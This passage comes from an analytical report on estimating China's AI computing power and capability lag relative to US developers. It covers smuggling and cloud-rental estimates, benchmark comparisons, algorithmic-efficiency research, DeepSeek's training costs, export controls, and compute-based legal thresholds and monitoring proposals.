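These errors can add up instead of cancelling out. A developer that is short of chips has good reason to run them longer, use them more carefully and work harder on its methods, so an analyst who takes every figure from a company with plenty of chips would underestimate the rival at every step. But a rival with poor networking equipment might get only 25% utilisation, in which case the home figure would be too high.

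### How many chips China has

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by an H100's. It adds up shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and estimated access to Western cloud services, and arrives at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China.

A second ChinaTalk article works from demand, estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for the work they do, and gets 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. The second analyst admits that the demand method involves more guesswork and that both of them could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

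*Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. One clue is in customs records, where China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap is typical of smuggling, but it shows the value of the missing goods, not the number of chips in them.

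Rented chips are even harder to count, because they never cross a border. A Chinese company can train a model in an American-owned data centre. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much spare capacity the cloud companies have and how much of it goes to Chinese customers. The lower figure would add about a third to the two million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, while the upper would make the total more than five times as large. Cloud companies may know the actual figure, but they do not publish it.

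The American figures are more certain. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone had around five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. A 71% share would give the five companies about 14 million, roughly five times ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

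The ratio is rough, and it compares chips by who owns them rather than who uses them. Chinese customers may be using some of the 14 million chips, and ChinaTalk's total for China includes an allowance for these, so the same chips can be counted on both sides of the ratio.

### What the chips are doing

Most AI chips are not training frontier models. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total. Even a leading developer uses much of its compute for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as some estimates for all of China, and divided them about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, a larger share went to research.

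Research also covers much more than the final training run. Developers test ideas on small models, train versions they discard, and generate data for later models. Suppose the rival with 100,000 chips divides them as OpenAI did in 2025 and uses a fifth of its research chips for the final run. That run would get 10,000 chips and about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the first estimate.

The share is therefore one of the largest sources of error in the chain, and satellites and customs records cannot reduce that error. Analysts can also easily get the share wrong by assuming that a rival divides its chips as a familiar company does. OpenAI has about a billion users to serve, while a Chinese developer that gives its model away for others to run has less need to keep chips for customers and could put more of them into training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development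 inside frontier labs* lists how a developer allocates its compute as one of three figures the company wants AI developers to disclose.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts can also test a rival's finished models directly, without estimating its computing power. They usually express the result as a lag, meaning the time since American models reached the same level.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

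The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school testing, with models as the pupils and tasks as the exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success depends only on θ − δ. Each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

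DeepSeek's own figures are more flattering. On the tests it chose to report, V4 looked about equal to American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

| Models | Who measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
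| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3–6 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 solved 96% of the problems in one mathematics contest, against 99% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, so private tests deserve more weight. An analyst can also learn very little from a gap on a test where models solve nearly every problem, because the better model has no room to show its advantage.

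Opinions varied even more widely on the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The following day the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Four days later Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second in the world at preparing spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from large sets of files, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task.

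British and American government testers then assessed the model's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the latest frontier models. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 had therefore nearly caught up in one kind of work but was far behind in another, so its lag cannot be given as a single number of months.

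All these comparisons use released models, so the measured lag is the gap between what each side has chosen to release. Developers on both sides may have better unreleased models.

### Comparing the chips with the lag

A lag of seven or eight months could be long or short for a country with about a fifth of the compute, depending on how fast the leaders are moving.

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the leaders' training compute grows at that rate and nobody's methods improve, a developer with a fifth as much would be about 14 months behind the leaders, because compute that quadruples every year takes about 14 months to grow fivefold. By that reckoning, Chinese models are much better than you would expect from their chips.

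Now suppose that methods also become three times as efficient each year and that Chinese developers have the same methods as American ones. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so a fivefold increase takes only about eight months. In that case, Chinese models are almost exactly where one would expect from their chips, and no special Chinese efficiency is needed to explain the result.

The lag would also be eight months if Chinese developers had only a tenth of the leaders' compute but methods twice as efficient, because their effective compute would again be a fifth of the leaders'. A Chinese developer with even less compute could have the same lag if distillation made up the difference.

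The lag therefore shows how well Chinese developers are doing but not what methods they are using. It is shorter than it should be if chips alone determined progress, yet no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, which would be odd if chips no longer mattered. To judge where the truth lies between those extremes, an analyst has to know something about Chinese methods, which can't be learned by comparing the two countries' total computing power.

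### A test on a company at home

In December 2026 outsiders could check their estimates of compute against data from a developer on their own side. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, gives data on how the models of the company, the American developer of Claude, had improved since 2023.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute its models needed. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributed recent gains in capability more to better algorithms than to larger training runs.

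Outsiders had made this mistake before. In March 2025 Willison (2025) posted a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to say that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, showed how one of them could go wrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had worked backwards from what it costs to run Anthropic's Opus 4 models and what the company charges for them. That gave an estimate of how many parameters a model uses at a time. A standard rule then gives the training compute:

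operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

Nesov had assumed a model with 650 billion parameters, trained on 120 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the total grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model also gets more text. Cutting the parameters by less than a third therefore roughly halved the total, and halving the tokens per parameter halved it again.

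Neither assumption was unreasonable. Nesov had also assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but which chips process at least twice as fast. Nesov now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers. As with the SS-6's fuel tanks, the estimate relied on a plausible guess about design instead of a measurement, and readers could not tell from the final figure which parts were guesses.

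The disclosure is a limited test. Nesov points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate the average error.

The error is still a problem for anyone judging a foreign developer by its compute. These outsiders were wrong by a factor of four about a company that works in English, sells its models to the public and publishes long technical reports, so an error this large doesn't require misunderstanding a foreign culture. An analyst judging a Chinese developer also uses American models as the standard. Suppose the analyst learns that a Chinese model took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and believes that a comparable Claude model took 3 × 10²⁶. The Chinese model appears to have taken a quarter of the compute, when the two may have taken the same amount. The analyst has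 assumed that the rival uses the home country's methods and has also misunderstood those methods.

The last step in the chain, from effective compute to capability, did no better. AI companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Kaplan's figures include a score for pretraining, called loss, where lower is better, and a general capability score in which higher is better:

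| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equal after pretraining, the first stage of training, but differed greatly after the second stage. An analyst who could see only pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. An analyst can therefore count a rival's operations correctly and still misjudge its model by assuming that the rival divided them between the stages as domestic developers did for an older model.

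### Evidence that compute is a real constraint

Anthropic still needs chips even if its training runs are small. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the speed and utilisation in the first example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

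Much of the rest goes to customers. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments and produce training data. Those experiments produce the better algorithms that keep the final run small. An outsider who looked only at the final run would conclude that a rival needs few chips, because they would overlook the many chips used for the experiments.

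Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a simple model, in which

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. A developer with a fifth of the leader's research compute and the same labour would improve its methods at slightly less than half the leader's speed. To make up the difference, it would need almost four times as much labour. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this exact formula. It depends on the fact that neither input can fully replace the other. For example, researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work.

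Two well-known arguments for chip controls rest on similar reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend as much as before or more to train better models, so whoever has more chips stays ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim and two colleagues, argued that a more efficient method lets a developer with few chips reach a level that used to be out of reach, but also lets the developer with the most chips reach a level nobody had reached before. Anthropic gains commercially if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, which is a reason to check Amodei's argument against other evidence.

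The best evidence comes from China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China's leading AI developers have repeatedly said that access to compute is a core limit on their ability to compete at the frontier. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies may exaggerate a shortage to win government support or excuse a weak model, but they are less likely to pay smugglers for chips they do not need. Epoch AI thinks hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled into China, which suggests that the shortage is real.

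The belief that compute constrains Chinese companies is not mirror imaging, because this evidence comes from what those companies say and buy. The evidence is more like the shipments of Bitterfeld calcium, from which analysts learned what the Soviet bomb programme was using, than like Groves's list of what the Americans had needed. But it supports a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it. A shortage of chips slows a developer's research and limits how many users it can serve. An analyst cannot tell from the shortage which capabilities the developer can reach with the chips it has.

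### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Rhodium Group thinks the controls hold China's total compute well below America's, and that smuggling, renting and distillation only partly make up the difference.

It is hard to judge whether the policy works. An official who tracks the number of chips in China could see it stay low and miss rapid improvement in Chinese models, while one who tracks the models could see Kimi K3 and decide that the controls had failed. But on the assumptions used earlier, a developer with a fifth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods stays about eight months behind and improves its models just as quickly as they do, for as long as the ratio and the pace hold. A good new Chinese model can therefore appear even when the controls are working, and the useful question is whether it would have come sooner without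 them.

Export controls also don't stop Chinese companies from using chips that stay outside China. ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. Without such rules, the government cannot know how much compute Chinese companies are using or what they are using it for.

### Laws that count operations

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide whether a model is a frontier model and its developer has special safety duties. Legislators who set such a threshold assume that a model below it is unlikely to be among the most capable. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were below the threshold, and Kaplan thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without ever crossing it.

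Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the number to 10²⁵. Anyone trying to find such a training run from outside would then have to look for a much smaller cluster. By the first formula, 10²⁶ operations take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, and 10²⁵ take about 2,900. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate the larger cluster needs about 32 megawatts. The smaller one needs about three, which is less power than the secret centrifuge plant that Union Carbide described in 1960.

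A low computing-power threshold is workable in California because a company there can report its training runs to the state. It is much less useful for monitoring a rival that does not report.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that this loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model and have independent evaluators work inside the companies. All of these methods need the developer's cooperation.

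### Agreements to slow down

Some proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on governments finding and monitoring every large group of chips. One, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the theory that nobody could use them without a cluster that inspectors were already watching. backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for such plans, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or might be already. Another commenter thought that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had supposed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

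Nesov was less worried. If better methods had recently made training three times as efficient, and Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows in advance. Any reassurance also weakens over time, because each improvement in methods lowers the requirement while the inspectors' list of large clusters stays the same.

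Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what every chip is doing and let auditors check the logs. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of compute it spends on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede that companies could cheat on a basic version of the system, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. The logs would show how companies use their chips, which is the hardest part for outsiders to see, but a government could use this method only on chips whose owners had let the auditors in.

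### Deterrence and gradual gains

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on early warning even more heavily in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing, which seems possible because the data centres are huge.

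Such a threat works best against a sudden build-up. A rival that doubled its number of chips would need new buildings, power lines and deliveries, and other states could object before it finished. Better methods give them no similar point at which to object. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 chips in the same buildings for three years and doubles its algorithmic efficiency each year. By the end it can do what would have taken 800,000 chips at the start, with no change in its electricity use. The Soviets increased their enrichment in much the same way, by stacking centrifuges in the halls of old diffusion plants.

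Sabotage might still work, since the developer would need its chips throughout development, but it would be hard to decide when to threaten it. Waiting for new construction would take too long, but a state that no longer trusted chip counts might treat an ordinary data centre as a weapon. Testing the rival's released models would help only if they were its best. In November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models than any they had released.

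## Reaching the same AI capability with less computing power

An analyst who has estimated a rival's physical compute still needs its algorithmic efficiency to work out its effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

To estimate the rival's efficiency, the analyst has to know how fast methods improve and whether the rival has the same ones.

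### How researchers measure progress in methods

The simplest approach is to pick a test and compare how much compute developers needed to pass it in different years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

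*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects later estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency multiplied by about 2.7 each year. The uncertainty range was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly factor of 6.3 to 1.8.

A single test stops being useful after a year or two, because new models score nearly 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Like CAISI, they assumed that a model's result depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

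score = σ(α × (C − D))

where α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the researchers could also compare models that had no test in common. Epoch AI uses this approach for its capabilities index.

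They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The leading models usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Llama models from the American company Meta. The small and large models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their capability should come from compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

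e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 7–50 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50 per year. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was a factor of nine per year.

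All three model families came from Meta, an American company. An analyst who applies the sixfold figure to a Chinese developer assumes that its models gain from extra compute at the same rate as Meta's did.

The method also requires each model's training compute, which outsiders often have to guess. Kaplan's disclosure showed that they had usually guessed too high for Anthropic's models. Overestimates for recent models make progress in methods look slower than it was. For example, if outsiders estimated compute correctly at the start of a two-year period but overstated it fourfold at the end, a measured gain of six times a year would correspond to a true gain of twelve times a year.

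The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the efficiency gain at two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, puts it at three to 60. Falling prices are a poor measure of this gain because part of the drop comes from cheaper chips and business decisions. The price of running a model of fixed capability has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate for open-weight models that adjusts for hardware and is only 3.2 times a year.

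### Methods that need a lot of compute

These estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind most language models, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their combined gain was only about a third of what multiplying the separate gains would suggest. Even after including improvements they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, while the study of 231 models had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

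They explain this by proposing that some methods help more at larger scale. An older design called an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By their extrapolation, two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale): the switch to transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation, but the pattern within their experiments is clear.

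*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the idea with two formulas. The usual one is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. The alternative, which the paper offers as an extreme case, is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and A rises from 10 to 100. Under the usual formula, both become ten times as capable. Under the alternative, the leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the follower's stays at 100. The follower could know every new method and still gain no capability until it had more chips.

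Another possible explanation in the same paper is that developers found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time and looked for methods that would help. A developer that cannot get more chips has reason to look for different methods. If so, an analyst who assumes that all progress needs scale is projecting the priorities of companies with plenty of chips onto the rival.

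Researchers also disagree about how much methods have contributed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) concludes that compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, drove most progress at the frontier, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to algorithms. Inflated estimates of the leaders' compute may explain part of the disagreement. The 2026 paper also found that one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that gap equals more than two years of progress, so an industry average is a poor estimate for any particular company.

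### How long a follower takes to catch up

Suppose a leader trains with R times as much compute as a follower. The follower gets no more chips, but its methods become a times as efficient each year. After t years its effective compute has grown by aᵗ, and it reaches the leader's present level when aᵗ = R. The time this takes is

t = ln R ÷ ln a

For a tenfold deficit and a sixfold yearly gain, t = 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 1.3 years.

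| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fivefold deficit | Tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |

An analyst who ignored progress in methods would conclude that the follower could never reach the same capability without more chips. That would repeat Groves's mistake of treating the resources his own side had used as the minimum needed. But the formula assumes that gains from better methods do not depend on scale. If they do, a follower with few chips will take longer than the formula predicts.

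By the time the follower matches the leader's current model, 1.3 years later, the leader will have improved too. If the leader uses the same methods, its effective compute also grows sixfold a year, and it still has ten times as much as the follower. If its physical compute also quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, its advantage grows to about 59 times.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of using computing power more efficiently. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

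A shortage of chips delays a rival's ability to automate a certain kind of cyberattack but may not prevent it. Whether the rival will take the lead in AI depends much more on how many chips it has, because better methods help the leader as well as the rival.

A follower could close the gap by improving its methods faster than the leader does. If the follower's efficiency rose sixfold a year and the leader's fourfold, while the ratio of their chips stayed the same, a tenfold gap would close in ln 10 ÷ ln(6/4), or about 5.7 years. The follower would have to keep at least some of its discoveries to itself for this to happen.

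Secrecy has mostly favoured the leaders. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. But DeepSeek has described its methods in detail, so American companies can copy them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could make developers with less compute take much longer to catch up, but argues that they will still do so in the long run if some progress continues to spread.

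The gap can also close when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader cannot get far ahead on a task like that. If a military or commercial use requires only a certain level of performance, a rival that reaches it a year late may be at no disadvantage afterwards.

### How DeepSeek built V3

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several choices that saved compute.

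DeepSeek-V3's most important saving in computing power came from a design called mixture of experts. The model contains many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule that each token requires six operations per parameter used. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many. In this design, some experts can receive too many tokens while others go unused. Developers usually add a penalty during training to distribute tokens more evenly, which can make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek found a way to do without the penalty.

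DeepSeek also reduced the memory V3 needs. A language model stores data about each token it has read so it can use it later. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. During training, V3 learned to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, so it learned more from the same text. To save time, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

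The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to satisfy the export rules of the time. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days.

These numbers are physically plausible, though some people doubted them. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, a third of an H100's peak speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check. It used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours and concluded that DeepSeek was still subject to the known scaling laws.

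Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. If the two models trained on about the same amount of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

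### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million. It stated in its technical report that this covered only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had already tested its version of mixture of experts and its memory-saving method in a previous model, V2, so the figure excluded the cost of developing them, as well as salaries, data and failed runs. Heise's *DeepSeek* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believed $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total cost.

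Many people compared DeepSeek's figure for V3 with estimates for American models. The Stanford AI Index estimated that the compute for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, roughly 30 times as much. V3 used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours, which explains a factor of 11. The remaining factor of nearly three comes from the assumed price per chip-hour, which was $2 for V3 and works out at $5.50 for Llama.

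Comparing the cost of V3's final training run with an American company's whole budget was even more misleading, because an American developer's final run is also a small part of what it spends.

### R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It started from V3 and added reinforcement learning, which the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper explains. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them automatically, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The training then made answers that beat the group's average more likely:

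advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A common older method trains a second large model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Using the group's average instead saved the compute needed for that model.

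DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without showing it any human examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added examples and further training to make the final R1's output easier to read and the model more useful for other work. Together, these stages took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's training. That sum again excludes earlier experiments, including some with a smaller model on different chips.

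| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 at reasoning but recalled far fewer obscure facts. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. Critics said DeepSeek had also trained on American models' outputs. If so, some of its savings came from using those models rather than from more efficient computing.

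### Shock or trend

Between 24 and 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains that investors took DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, but prices moved only after people started using R1 and outside analyses circulated. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so Taboga does not attribute the whole fall to DeepSeek.

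Before chip shares fell, investors seem to have assumed that building a frontier model required American levels of spending. The selloff suggests that some then overcorrected. Over the next eighteen months, demand for AI chips did not decline, and use of both open and closed models grew.

Policy analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same model. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use chips more efficiently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) called V3 "not a unique breakthrough" and considered its cost in line with the steady improvement of methods. He wrote that V3 performed nearly as well as American models 7–10 months older, and that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

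His figures allow a rough check of the trend. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million and methods become six times as efficient each year, matching the older model 7–10 months later should cost $7–11 million. If it means $20 million, the range is $4.5–7 million, which includes V3's reported cost. If methods become only three times as efficient each year, the two starting points together give $8–16 million. V3's cost was therefore between about a third of the trend cost and the full trend cost. That is impressive engineering, but the saving is far smaller than the 30-fold one in the popular comparison.

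American developers could also build models with relatively little computing power. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI that also uses mixture of experts. That is fewer hours than V3 took, even though OpenAI has far more chips than DeepSeek. Scarcity may have encouraged DeepSeek to economise, as Brookings argued, but developers with plenty of chips also had reason to do so.

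### What Chinese developers have done since

The lag has changed little. Amodei put DeepSeek V3 7–10 months behind in January 2025, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. That November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. These estimates do not all use the same method, but none suggests that the gap is closing. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, methods would have become more than 25 times as efficient between the first estimate and the last. A steady lag despite such gains is what one would expect if Chinese developers gained access to older capabilities while the American leaders used similar improvements to move ahead.

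Chinese developers have kept improving their methods. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report shows that the basic version of V4-Flash, before its final stages of training, beat that of the larger V3.2 on most tests. According to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), V4-Flash's successor, V4.1-Flash, stores about 890 bytes per token, roughly an eightieth of what V3 needed. An October update cut the cost of a typical task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 and improved programming, but made no clear difference to general reasoning.

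These savings are mostly in running a model, which may still have been expensive to train. The savings are also modest compared with American models of similar ability. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance. In 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

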